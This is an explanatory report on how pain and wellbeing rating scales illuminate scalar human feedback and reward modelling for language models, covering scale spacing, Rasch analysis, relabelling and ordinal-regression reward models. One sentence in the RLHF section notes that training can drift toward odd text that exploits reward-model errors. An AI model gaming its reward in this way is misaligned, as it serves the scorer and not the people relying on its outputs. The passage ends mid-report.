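# What clinical pain and wellbeing scales teach about scalar human feedback for AI

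## How feelings and judgments become numbers

A rating scale turns something a person feels or judges into a number. Doctors use rating scales for pain, statistics offices use them for satisfaction with life, and companies that build language models use them for the quality of a model's responses. In AI, a human judgment recorded as one number, such as a 1 to 5 rating of a response, is usually called scalar feedback. People who give these judgments are called raters, and people who rate their own pain or wellbeing are called patients or respondents.

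Pain and wellbeing researchers have spent decades finding out how people's ratings go wrong. AI developers came to the problem later, and their use of ratings is more demanding. They train one model to predict raters' judgments, then train the language model to score well according to that predictor, so quirks in how raters use a scale can affect how the language model behaves.

### The scales and their uses

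On the numeric rating scale, the simplest of the pain scales, a patient picks a whole number from 0 to 10, where 0 means no pain and 10 means something like the worst pain imaginable. The visual analogue scale is an unnumbered line, usually 100 mm long, with a description at each end, and the patient marks the point that matches their pain. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* (Gries, Berry and colleagues, 2018) describes how someone then measures the distance from the lower end with a ruler to get a score from 0 to 100, which is why the printed length of the line matters. A verbal rating scale offers a list of words, such as mild, moderate and severe.

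Trials of chronic pain treatments usually include these scales in their primary outcome, the main result used to judge the treatment, according to *Response scale selection in adult pain measures* (Safikhani, Gries and colleagues, 2018). After reviewing the evidence, Safikhani and colleagues favoured the 0 to 10 numbers, though these were only slightly better in measurement quality. Staff also find numbers easier to collect and score than marks on a line.

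Hospital clinicians also use the number to inform treatment. After surgery, a mark up to 30 mm usually counts as mild pain, one up to 70 mm as moderate, and anything higher as severe, according to *Utility of unidimensional and functional pain assessment tools in adult postoperative patients* (Baamer, Iqbal and colleagues, 2022). Almost all of the 20 American providers interviewed for *Beyond Average*, a study of chronic pain care, ask their patients for a number, but many complained that some patients keep reporting the same high number when other signs, such as what the patient can physically do, point to improvement.

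The standard measure of wellbeing is a single question. In its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends this wording for official surveys: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". By the OECD's count, close to 90% of member states collect life satisfaction data in national household surveys. Governments can publish the average or the share of people who answer 4 or below. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses life satisfaction as one of seven headline measures of national wellbeing, and its *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026) put the share of adults with low life satisfaction at 4.9% for the last quarter of 2025. The OECD's 2025 update added a 0 to 10 pain rating to the same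 three-question module, so the pain and wellbeing traditions now overlap.

### What the number stands for

A person turns a feeling or judgment into a number on a scale by a rule called the reporting function, which nobody observes. If s is the strength of a patient's pain and f is the reporting function, the patient gives the number r = f(s). The doctor sees only r, so if it rises from 5 to 7, the doctor cannot tell from the number alone whether s or f has changed.

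At a minimum, we hope f never gives more pain a lower number. The scale is then ordinal, which means its numbers show only the order of pain levels. On an interval scale, equal steps also mean equal differences. In degrees Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 15 is the same change as going from 20 to 25.

Averaging ordinal scores can mislead, because an ordinal scale puts levels of pain in order without showing how far apart they are. Suppose two patients on one ward both report 5, while two on another report 2 and 8. Both wards average 5. But if the steps near the top of the scale cover more pain than the steps near the bottom, the second ward is in more pain overall. The patients rank in the same order whether or not the steps are equal, so an ordinal scale can't show which ward is worse off.

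Most users of these scales assume the interval reading, in which the steps are equal. The OECD recommends reporting means. Baamer and colleagues fault several reliability studies for treating ranked pain scores as continuous quantities. *Metric Anatomy of Pain* (Valero Quintero, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) gives a fall of 2 points or of 30% as a common convention for the smallest change that matters to a patient. The 2-point rule assumes equal steps. The 30% rule also assumes that 0 is a true zero, since percentages make sense only if it is. The two rules can conflict. A patient who goes from 9 to 7 meets the 2-point rule but has improved by only 22%. Experiments can test whether the steps are equal.

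### Reliability, validity and responsiveness

Researchers judge a scale by three properties, and pain scales do respectably on all of them.

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a scale gives the same result twice when nothing has changed. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people rather than from changes between occasions. Valero Quintero and colleagues set 0.70 as the acceptable minimum. Baamer and colleagues report 0.79 for the visual analogue scale, from one study of 22 surgical patients (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.91). For the numeric scale, they report 0.80 to 0.94 in a larger study, with the lowest figure among older patients with mild cognitive impairment.

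Two sets of ratings can correlate highly even when few people give exactly the same rating twice. *Lack of interchangeability between visual analogue and verbal rating pain scales* found that only 11% to 26% of patients, depending on the kind of pain, marked the same level on the line twice, while 87% to 100% chose the same word twice. The line has a hundred possible positions, so small differences are almost certain, but they barely lower the correlation.

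Validity is the degree to which a scale measures what its users take it to measure. This is harder to check because there is no direct measure of pain to compare against. Most studies therefore test convergent validity, which is agreement with other pain scales. Valero Quintero and colleagues report a figure of 0.86 for agreement between the numeric and visual scales. Across the 13 studies of surgical patients that Baamer and colleagues gathered, correlations between simple pain scales ran from 0.5 to 0.9. This agreement is weaker evidence of validity than it looks, because it may come from the same person bringing the same habits to both scales rather than from both scales following the pain. Correlations were lower when researchers compared the simple scales with the McGill Pain Questionnaire, a longer instrument that covers the quality, emotional side and strength of pain.

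Responsiveness is the ability of a scale to register real change. It is often measured by the standardized response mean, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Angst, Verra and colleagues (2008), in *Responsiveness of five condition-specific and generic outcome assessment instruments for chronic pain*, followed 273 patients through a four-week hospital programme and got 0.57 for the numeric scale. In *Self-management advice, exercise and foot orthoses for plantar heel pain*, a pilot trial, scores on the same kind of scale fell by 2.6 points on average with a standard deviation of 2.5, which gives 1.04. The statistic depends on how much, and how uniformly, the patients improved as well as on the scale's sensitivity, so the higher figure does not mean that the scale had become nearly twice as sensitive. Baamer and colleagues reject it as a test of responsiveness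 because it measures the size of a change, not whether the change was real. The heel-pain trial also used a better check, comparing changes in the score with the patients' own overall judgment of how far they had improved, and found a correlation of 0.60.

Reviewers disagree about how strong the evidence for these scales is. Valero Quintero and colleagues give both scales the top overall grade. Baamer and colleagues, who looked only at patients after surgery and applied strict criteria, rate the evidence on reliability and responsiveness as low quality.

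A pain scale can do well on test-retest reliability, convergent validity and responsiveness even if two patients' sevens refer to different amounts of pain. This can happen if each patient has a private reporting function and sticks to it. One might give a 7 to any pain that interrupts sleep, while another reserves 7 for broken bones. Test-retest reliability will be excellent, and the private rules can even raise the coefficient, because a stable habit of rating high or low counts as a stable difference between people. Convergent validity will look fine too, since each patient carries the habit from one scale to the next. The scale will still be responsive, because responsiveness compares patients with their earlier selves.

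In *Imagined Examples of Painful Experiences Provided by Chronic Low Back Pain Patients*, Griffin, Antoniak and colleagues (2020) studied this gap by asking 149 people with back pain to list and rate other painful events, some milder than their current pain, some similar and some worse. Nearly everyone who listed childbirth rated it 10, but ratings for muscle cramps ranged from 1 to 10. One patient rated both their back pain and an hour-old paper cut 7. Another, whose back pain was a 6, rated a burn from a curling iron 2.

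Some of that spread must come from the events themselves, since one cramp can be far worse than another. An earlier experiment that Griffin and colleagues discuss avoids this problem by using cold water at set temperatures. Average ratings followed the temperature, as expected. But individual ratings varied so much that 4 and 7 both lay within one standard deviation of the average at every temperature tested, so one person's rating of 6 was weak evidence of how cold the water was. Even with the temperature fixed, we can't tell whether the water hurt some people more or whether they used the numbers differently.

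Griffin and colleagues criticize relying on a single number from a single patient, but they do not conclude that trials should drop the scale. A trial averages over many people's private rules for choosing a number, and if it assigns patients to treatments at random, both groups should contain a similar mix of rules. Similarly, OECD reviewers acknowledge that people use the life satisfaction scale differently but still find the data meaningful for policy.

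### From one judgment to a trained model

AI developers face the same unobserved step in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they then train models on the resulting judgments. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers start with a language model that has learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it on good example answers. They use human judgments to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. They then train the language model further so that its responses score higher.

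In one judgment from the survey, a rater compared two language models' answers to a question about who was president of South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer. Recorded as a comparison, this judgment consists of the question, the preferred response and the other response. It does not show how much better the rater found the second answer, or whether the rater cared more about the name or the advice.

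Developers train the reward model on many thousands of such records. It is usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with a small component that outputs a single number. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the internal summary of a question and response is a list of 4,096 numbers. A simple reward component multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results into one score, which has to reflect whatever made the Ramaphosa answer better.

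To learn the weights from comparisons, developers need a formula that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance that a rater chooses response A over response B to the difference between their scores:

```
P(A over B) = e^rA / (e^rA + e^rB) = 1 / (1 + e^-(rA - rB))
```

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that raters will choose the Ramaphosa answer about 82% of the time. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. It is 0.20 if the rater chose the Ramaphosa answer and 1.70 if the rater chose the Zuma answer. If the scores were equal, the prediction would be 50% and the penalty would be 0.69 for either choice. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty over all the comparisons.

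Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. The constant could even vary from one question to the next without affecting any prediction, because both responses in a pair answer the same question. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparisons alone do not show that a response scoring 2.0 on a history question is as good as one scoring 2.0 on a cooking question. Similarly, two patients who both rate their pain as seven may not be in equal pain.

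The formula gives a gap of 1.5 when raters split about 82 to 18, so the gap reflects how consistently they prefer one response, which may not match how strongly they prefer it.

Further training nevertheless treats the gap as a quantity. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Unchecked, this process can drift towards odd text that exploits errors in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues write the goal as the average reward minus τ times a measure of that drift. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With τ at 1, the gap of 1.5 multiplies the ratio of the Ramaphosa answer's probability to the Zuma answer's by about 4.5. With τ at 0.5,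 the factor is about 20. A gap of 3 would make those factors about 20 and 400. This arithmetic requires the reward to be an interval scale rather than an ordinal one, which is also what a hospital assumes about pain scores when it averages them across patients.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the procedure: that a rater has a preference about the response, that the task captures that preference, and that pooling recovers the true signal when raters disagree. It argues that these assumptions hold far better for some judgments than for others, and that the field has no good way to tell which. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a related assumption, that each pair of responses has a fixed probability that a rater will prefer one over the other, and that disagreement is noise around that probability. In pain research terms,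 this amounts to giving all raters the same reporting function and treating departures from it as random error.

### Why comparisons, and what developers use now

To get a score for each response, developers mostly had raters compare responses rather than score them directly, partly because they thought absolute ratings were inconsistent. Two raters may give the same response a 3 and a 4, and the same rater may be stricter on some occasions than on others. Comparisons avoid much of this problem because raters who use different numbers will still pick the same winner, as long as each gives better responses higher numbers and holds both responses to the same standard. Raters can also compare two answers far more easily than they can write a perfect one, which is the reason Liu and colleagues give for adding a comparison stage after training on example answers.

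Comparisons keep the number off the rater's form, but the reward model puts it back. Numbers also come in at the collection stage more often than the word "comparison" suggests. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter that describes practice as of 2026, sets out the main formats:

| Format | What the rater records | What training usually takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | One number for one response, for example 1 to 5 | Often only background data; sometimes developers pair a high-rated response with a lower-rated one |
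| Graded comparison | Which response is better and by how much, in 5 or 8 steps | Often only which one is better |
| Thumbs up or down | Good or bad, for one response | The direction, in methods designed for it |
| AI grader | Scores or choices from a language model in place of a person | The same as for human data |

Training on comparisons remains the common practice, according to Lambert, and the most common way to collect them is on a graded scale. A 5-step scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and the rater's answer is a single whole number, as it is with a rating. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used 8 steps, which rules out a tie, and then reduced each answer to which response was better before training the reward model. With this method, the reward model never receives the raters' judgments of how much better one response is.

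Thumbs up or down feedback comes mostly from ordinary chatbot users, not hired raters. It is the coarsest of these scales, and it resembles an absolute rating more than a comparison because the user judges one response on its own. Some training methods can use it directly. AI graders can work in any of the formats. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, a language model scored several responses to each prompt, and developers built comparisons by pairing the top-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. The resulting training data look like choices between two responses but began as absolute ratings.

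Some training now works without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues cover methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. For mathematics problems and some precise instructions, a program can check the answer, so the developer doesn't need a rater's opinion of it.

How much each format contributes to the leading models is not public. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent public sets of human judgments are HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, from the chip maker NVIDIA.

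## Whether the steps on a rating scale are equal

Suppose three raters score one response from each of two language models on a scale from 1 to 5. Model A's response gets 3, 3 and 3, while model B's gets 1, 2 and 5. A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.67. But the raters may not have treated the five labels as equally spaced. If they save 5 for something outstanding, the labels might be worth 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. A's mean is still 3, but B's rises to 3.67, even though the raters gave the same ratings and the labels are in the same order.

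Comparing medians would avoid the problem. A's median rating is 3 and B's is 2, so A stays ahead however we space the labels. But hospitals, statistics offices and AI developers mostly use means and differences, which depend on whether going from 2 to 3 is the same change as going from 8 to 9.

### Evidence that pain scales are close to linear

In *The validation of visual analogue scales as ratio scale measures*, Price and colleagues (1983) applied a heated probe to the forearms of chronic pain patients and healthy volunteers for five seconds at a time, at six temperatures from 43 to 51 °C. Participants marked each sensation on a visual analogue scale. The marks rose faster than the temperature, which alone doesn't count against the scale because pain may rise faster too. A better test compared the marks with estimates of how many times stronger one temperature felt than another, for pairs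 such as 47 and 49 °C. The curve fitted to the marks predicted these ratios. On this evidence, the visual analogue scale is a ratio scale, which is an interval scale with a true zero, so a mark at 60 mm stands for twice as much pain as one at 30 mm.

Myles and colleagues tried a simpler test in 1999. They asked patients recovering from surgery to mark their pain, and then to mark it again once they felt it had halved. Myles and Urquhart repeated the test with 22 patients in severe pain (*The Linearity of the Visual Analogue Scale*, 2005). *Acute Pain Management*, a clinical handbook, cites the two studies as showing that the scale is linear for mild to moderate pain and for severe pain.

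Both kinds of test rely on people's judgments of halves and ratios, which may depend on the same habits with numbers that people use when marking the line. A patient who remembers marking 60 mm and decides that the pain has halved may aim for 30 mm. The mark would then agree with the judgment even if equal distances on the line represented unequal amounts of pain.

### What a Rasch analysis does, and what it found

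In a Rasch analysis, nobody has to judge a half or a ratio. The researcher works out the width of each step from the pattern of many answers. The method is easiest to understand with an exam, where a statistician can use the pupils' answers to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. The chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two:

```
P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^-(ability - difficulty))
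```

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with a pupil and a question in place of two responses. For pain scales, the patient's level of pain replaces ability, and each position on the scale has a threshold, which is the level of pain at which a patient is equally likely to choose that position or the one below. If the steps are equal, the thresholds are evenly spaced.

Kersten, White and Tennant (2014), in *Is the Pain Visual Analogue Scale Linear and Responsive to Change?*, analysed marks from 221 people waiting for a hip or knee replacement. Each patient marked a line every day for a week, and the researchers treated the seven days as seven questions in one test. They halved the scores to a range of 0 to 50, because a pen mark can be more than a millimetre wide. They then estimated every patient's pain and every threshold between scores together. Where patients' marks differ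 a lot but their overall pain differs only a little, the thresholds lie close together, and each step on that part of the line represents a small difference in pain.

After removing 15 patients whose answers did not fit the model, Kersten and colleagues converted the marks into equal-interval units, again from 0 to 50. Their conversion table for one of the seven days gives very uneven steps:

| Stretch of the line | Raw points (halved scale) | Converted points | Converted value of one raw point |
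|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 mm | 5 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| 30 to 50 mm | 10 | 4.3 | 0.43 |
| 50 to 70 mm | 10 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| 90 to 100 mm | 5 | 13.8 | 2.8 |

A point near either end of the scale is worth about six times as much as a point in the middle. By these figures, going from 80 to 90 mm is about one and a half times as large a change as going from 20 to 30 mm. The conversion also made the scale less responsive. The standardized response mean over the study was 0.62 with raw scores and 0.39 with converted ones, so if the conversion is right, the raw figure was 59% too high. Kersten and colleagues conclude that trials should not use raw scores as a primary outcome.

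Other analyses of this kind found a similar pattern. *The Visual Analogue WOMAC 3.0 scale*, a study of an arthritis questionnaire, found that raw scores understate change at the ends of the line and overstate it in the middle. *Psychometric Properties of the Pain Numeric Rating Scale* (Saltychev, Vastamäki and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 0 to 10 ratings from 630 professional musicians in Finland, using a more general relative of the Rasch model. For shoulder pain, an answer of 1 covered a range of 0.7 on the model's scale of pain, a 4 covered 0.1, and a 9 covered 0.7. These figures are uncertain, especially at the top, because only one musician gave a 10 and 11 gave a 9. For most other parts of the body, the model could not produce usable estimates.

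### Why the two sides disagree

The disagreement was already heated before the 2014 analysis. In *How should we use the visual analogue scale (VAS) in rehabilitation outcomes?*, Price, Staud and Robinson (2012) accused Kersten and two co-authors of "faulty assertions that could have destructive consequences for pain measurement". Kersten and the co-authors replied that the studies at issue were consistent with the Rasch findings, because people in those studies had been exposed to only a very limited range of stimuli.

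The conversion table partly supports this reply. Between 30 and 70 mm, each raw point adds nearly the same amount to the converted score, so an experiment confined to that range would find equal steps. But equal steps over part of a scale do not make it a ratio scale. When a patient's mark falls from 40 to 20 mm, the converted pain score falls by only 23%, whereas Myles and colleagues would say the pain has halved.

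The widest steps in the table are doubtful. Patients needed a score of at least 30 mm to enter the study, and Kersten and colleagues estimated the thresholds from the first week, when no patient's average was below 27 mm. The figure for the bottom 10 mm therefore probably depends more on the form of the model than on patients' marks. Such models also tend to stretch the ends of a scale with a fixed top and bottom.

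The converted units are equal in log odds, so equal distances correspond to equal changes in how reliably the marks separate one patient from another. Treating the units as equal amounts of pain requires a further assumption, similar to the assumption that a Bradley-Terry gap measures how strongly raters prefer a response.

So the steps seem roughly equal in the middle of the line, but whether they are equal at the ends is still disputed. Uneven steps may not matter much for many trials. *How to analyze the visual analogue scale* (2016) found that ordinary methods such as the t-test are almost as powerful as a method designed for ordinal scores, unless the scores bunch at one end. Uneven steps matter more for individual patients and for comparisons between people who start at different levels.

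The common rule for meaningful improvement, a drop in pain of 2 points or 30%, has the same weakness. Clinicians usually trace it to work by Farrar and colleagues in 2001. In *What Is the Numerical Nature of Pain Relief?* (2021), Vigotsky, Tiwari and colleagues point out that the two thresholds belong to incompatible models. Points are the right measure if treatment subtracts a fixed amount of pain, while percentages are the right measure if it removes a fixed share.

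Patients' own judgments seem to favour the percentage. Kersten and colleagues cite a study of people with injured limbs, in which a meaningful change averaged 13 mm for those who started below 34 mm and 28 mm for those who started at 67 mm or more. People may judge relief in proportion to the pain they had, or the steps on the scale may be unequal, and the study's results fit both explanations. Vigotsky and colleagues use simulations to show a further problem in trials. Some patients enter a trial on an unusually bad day and would have improved anyway, so patients with high starting scores show larger falls even when the treatment reduces everyone's pain by the same amount.

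### Relabelling the steps of a wellbeing scale

Economists have had a similar argument about life satisfaction scales. Bond and Lang argued in 2019 that one can reverse virtually any finding from such a scale by assigning different numbers to the steps while keeping their order. If so, we could not even use surveys to determine which of two groups is happier on average.

The ratings of models A and B show how a reversal works. A does better at the bottom of the scale, because all of its ratings are above 2 while two of B's three are 2 or lower. B does better at the top, because one of its ratings is above 3 and none of A's are. Widening the top steps therefore helps B, and widening the bottom steps helps A. If B had received 1, 2 and 3, A would have done at least as well at every point on the scale, and no relabelling could have put B ahead. In survey research, a finding can be reversed in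 the same way when, for example, a policy lifts some people out of misery but makes some very satisfied people a little less satisfied.

Bond and Lang's second objection is that people who give the same answer can still differ in happiness. Those who answer 7 in one group might all be slightly less happy than those who answer 7 in another, and the answers would not show it. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, consider this a minor problem in practice. When they measured life satisfaction both in whole numbers and on a continuous scale, the results were nearly identical.

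Kaiser and Lepinteur accept that relabelling can reverse many findings, but they ask how strange the new labels would have to be. To measure this, they take the gaps between neighbouring labels, rescale them so that they add up to one, and compare their standard deviation with the largest it could be:

```
C = SD(gaps) / max SD(gaps)
max SD(gaps) = √(K - 2) / (K - 1),  for a scale with K labels
```

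They call C the cost of a relabelling. It is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. For the values 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, C is 0.27. Model B could win with a much smaller C. A relabelling with a C of 0.11 is enough to make the two means equal, and the labels 1, 1.8, 2.5, 3.75 and 5, for which C is about 0.15, put B ahead by 2.6 to 2.5.

### How unequal people's steps are

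To find out how unevenly people space the steps on a scale, Kaiser and Lepinteur ran an online experiment in April 2026 with 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants first rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with a slider for each number and moved the sliders until the distances matched how they had understood the scale. The sliders started in random positions so that the screen did not suggest equal spacing, and participants had to spend at least a minute on the task.

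The average departure from equal steps was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on how the researchers handled careless answers. About 36% of participants said they had meant the steps to be exactly equal, roughly another third scored below 0.2, and very few scored above 0.5. Education, age and other characteristics explained little of the variation.

People may not know how they use a scale, but Kaiser and Lepinteur also tried methods that don't depend on introspection. In one, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height. The average height of people at each rating shows how wide the steps are, and their measure of unevenness came to 0.14. Doing the same with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. It is debatable whether people rate their height or weight the way they rate their satisfaction, as this approach assumes, but the methods have different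 weaknesses and all point to mild unevenness.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 wellbeing papers in leading economics journals. If any relabelling is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that something that seemed to raise wellbeing seems to lower it. The share falls to about 25% if relabelling stays within the realistic limit of 0.15 to 0.20 on their cost measure. Even that figure makes the literature look weaker than it is, because four-fifths of the estimates are for background variables that the papers never printed. Realistic relabelling reverses almost none of the results that the papers discuss and that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

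Statistical significance is less robust to relabelling. About 85% of the discussed results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose significance under a realistic relabelling, while 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stay significant at the 5% level whatever values the labels are given.

Relabelling a scale changes the relative sizes of effects much more easily than their signs. Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the effects of unemployment and income on wellbeing across the papers that measured both. The average ratio of the unemployment effect to the income effect can fall anywhere from -2 to -5 under realistic relabelling. In their example using 1.2 million American survey responses, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed, assuming equal steps. Allowing unequal steps with a cost of up to 0.2 turns that figure into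 a range from $186,000 to $312,000. A government could therefore be confident that unemployment is bad for people and still have little idea how much to spend on preventing it.

Other rating scales have these problems too. In the five leading economics journals, 41% of estimates from wellbeing scales can change sign under some relabelling, compared with 56% from risk-attitude scales and 58% from trust scales.

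### Where equal steps enter reward models

The training that follows reward modeling uses the size of the gap between scores, which unequal steps distort. Mild unevenness would matter less if developers needed only to know which response is better, because it rarely changes the order of two clearly different responses.

The assumption is easiest to see in regression, where developers train the reward model to predict a response's rating directly. They usually penalize the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, and predicting the mean minimizes that penalty. Given the ratings at the start of this section, the reward model would learn to score A's response 3 and B's 2.67, and further training would favour responses like A's. If the developers had coded the same five labels as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, that training would favour responses like B's.

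Graded comparisons don't remove the assumption, because developers who want to use the grades have to decide what "slightly better" and "much better" are worth. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways of doing so. Meta's researchers, when they built Llama 2, experimented with a fixed margin, which they subtracted from the gap between the two scores before calculating the penalty:

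```
penalty = -log( 1 / (1 + e^-(rA - rB - m)) )
m = 3 (significantly better), 2 (better), 1 (slightly better), 0 (negligibly better)
```

The scores of the two answers about South Africa's president are 1.5 apart. If the rater called the better one only negligibly better, the margin is 0 and the penalty is 0.20, as in ordinary Bradley-Terry training. If the rater called it significantly better, the margin is 3 and the penalty is 1.70. The gap would have to grow to 4.5 to bring the penalty back to 0.20. When the language model is later trained with τ at 1, the wider gap would raise the multiplier on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities from about 4.5 to about 90. So the margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which the developers picked by hand, can strongly affect what the language model learns to write.

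On HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's researchers instead multiplied the penalty by 3, 2 or 1, so that one strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. Apple's researchers treated the labels as probabilities. In an example from Afsharrad and colleagues, the four labels become 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these give gaps of about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. The top step is then two and a half times as wide as the bottom one, whereas the Llama 2 margins make all the steps equal. None of the three methods uses the raters' answers to work out the spacing.

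### Learning the steps from the data

Afsharrad and colleagues propose to estimate the spacing with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered labels. As in a Rasch analysis, thresholds divide a continuous quantity into steps, and the data determine where the thresholds lie. Here the quantity is the gap between the reward model's scores for two responses. The seven labels in NVIDIA's datasets, from -3 to +3, need six thresholds. The chance of any label is the chance of falling between the thresholds on either side of it:

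```
P(label) = σ(upper threshold - gap) - σ(lower threshold - gap)
where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^-x)
```

As an illustration, if the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 4, the formula gives a rater facing a gap of 1.5 a 23% chance of saying "slightly better", 42% for "better" and 8% for "significantly better". The remaining 27% covers ties and raters who prefer the other response. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to make the labels raters gave as likely as possible. If raters use "significantly better" only for very large differences, training can move the last threshold outwards.

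If the reward model already places every score gap between the right thresholds, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above one lowers the penalty further, so training would scale them up without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding a second penalty on the squares of the thresholds, so the overall size of the scores depends partly on a setting that the developers choose. The second penalty also affects the outermost thresholds most, so the data alone do not determine how wide the extreme steps are.

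The researchers trained three open language models, of 7 or 8 billion parameters, as reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which check whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The best version of ordinal regression, which makes the thresholds for preferring A mirror those for preferring B, scored higher overall than all three hand-set methods in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and test. Some of the margins were tiny, such as 0.807 against 0.805, and each result comes from a single training run. This is weaker than the consistent advantage that Afsharrad and colleagues describe. But the wellbeing results suggest that the spacing of the steps should matter least when a test checks only which response scores higher, as these do.

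The gains were clearer in predicting how strongly a rater preferred one response. On 448 test comparisons from HelpSteer2, ordinal regression predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. The best figures for the hand-set methods, using thresholds the researchers fitted after training, were 16.1% and 48.7%. Random guessing among seven labels would be exactly right about 14% of the time. On comparisons held out from HelpSteer3, ordinal regression was exactly right about 55% of the time and within one step about 85% of the time.

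Afsharrad and colleagues also compared it with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, using one model trained on HelpSteer2. The number of RewardBench pairs that the model ranked wrongly fell from 433 to 282. The average score gap in those pairs fell much more, from 3.8 to 0.5, but part of that drop may only be a change of units, because the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the scores small.

In another test, the researchers moved labels by one step to imitate badly calibrated raters. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. Thresholds can adjust to an error shared by the whole dataset, but they are less suited to differences between individual raters because the method learns a single set for everyone.

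Better predictions of strength do not prove that raters' steps are unequal. Ordinal regression trains the reward model on the labels, while the hand-set methods add thresholds only after training, so the improvement could come from that difference alone. To test the effect of spacing, researchers could train the same ordinal model twice, once with evenly spaced thresholds and once with freely spaced ones, and see how much the predictions improve.

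## How end labels and starting numbers shift ratings

A patient who rates their pain 7 out of 10 has to decide what a 10 would be. The end label at the top of the scale, such as "worst pain imaginable", gives them something to compare with. A number they have just seen can also affect the rating, even if it is unrelated to their pain. Psychologists call this the anchoring effect. Pain researchers often call end labels "anchors" too, although these work differently.

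Suppose patients rate their pain as a share of the worst pain they have in mind, and a number they have just seen then pulls the rating part of the way towards it:

```
rating = 10 × pain / worst pain in mind
rating after seeing a number = (1 - w) × rating + w × number
```

Two patients have the same pain, with a strength of 30 on some common measure. If one has a worst pain of 50 in mind and the other has 100, they answer 6 and 3 out of 10. A better end label could bring the answers together by giving both patients the same worst pain to compare with. Showing both patients an 8 before they answer would also bring the answers closer, but only by pulling them towards 8. With a weight w of 0.2 on the number shown, the answers become 6.4 and 4. The same pull would occur if the patients' pain really differed.

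### What people take a 10 to mean

Researchers do not agree on what to write at the top of a pain scale. *Chronic Pain Assessments in Children and Adolescents* (Lee, Rashid and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 46 studies and found 16 different wordings, from "very uncomfortable" and "severe pain" to "worst pain imaginable". Eight of the studies did not report a top label.

Patients don't always follow the end labels. *Communicating and understanding pain* (Collins, Renedo and Marston, 2020) reviews research in which some people with chronic pain read "no pain" as their usual pain, and some read the top of the scale as their own usual worst. Others doubt that they can imagine extreme pain. A patient who reads "no pain" as usual pain could report 0 every day while in constant pain.

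Griffin and colleagues asked 149 back pain patients to list and rate other painful events, and these patients also had very different ideas of a 10. Among the 797 imagined pains analysed, 10 was the most common rating, partly because the survey asked for up to five events worse than the patient's current pain. But the events rated 10 included being burned alive, plantar fasciitis, the loss of a dog and hitting a shin on a bar. Seven patients rated their own back pain 10, and two of them still listed worse pains, rating them above 10. One of them rated childbirth 14 and a cracked tooth 13.

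These patients nearly all gave childbirth a 10 but disagreed widely about muscle cramps. Some of the agreement about childbirth occurs because the scale stops at 10. Someone who thinks childbirth is slightly worse than a broken leg and someone who thinks it is far worse may both have to answer 10. The ratings therefore don't establish that people share an understanding of the top of the scale and disagree only about the middle.

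### Changing the words at the top

In *Pain as bad as you can imagine or extremely severe pain?*, Tin, Austria and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized trial to test whether references to imagination make pain ratings worse. They suspected that people with vivid imaginations imagine a more extreme worst pain, and so give the same pain a lower number. In their online survey of American adults with chronic pain, 424 people used a scale that ended at "pain as bad as you can imagine", the standard wording of the Brief Pain Inventory, a common questionnaire, and 405 used one that ended at "extremely severe pain".

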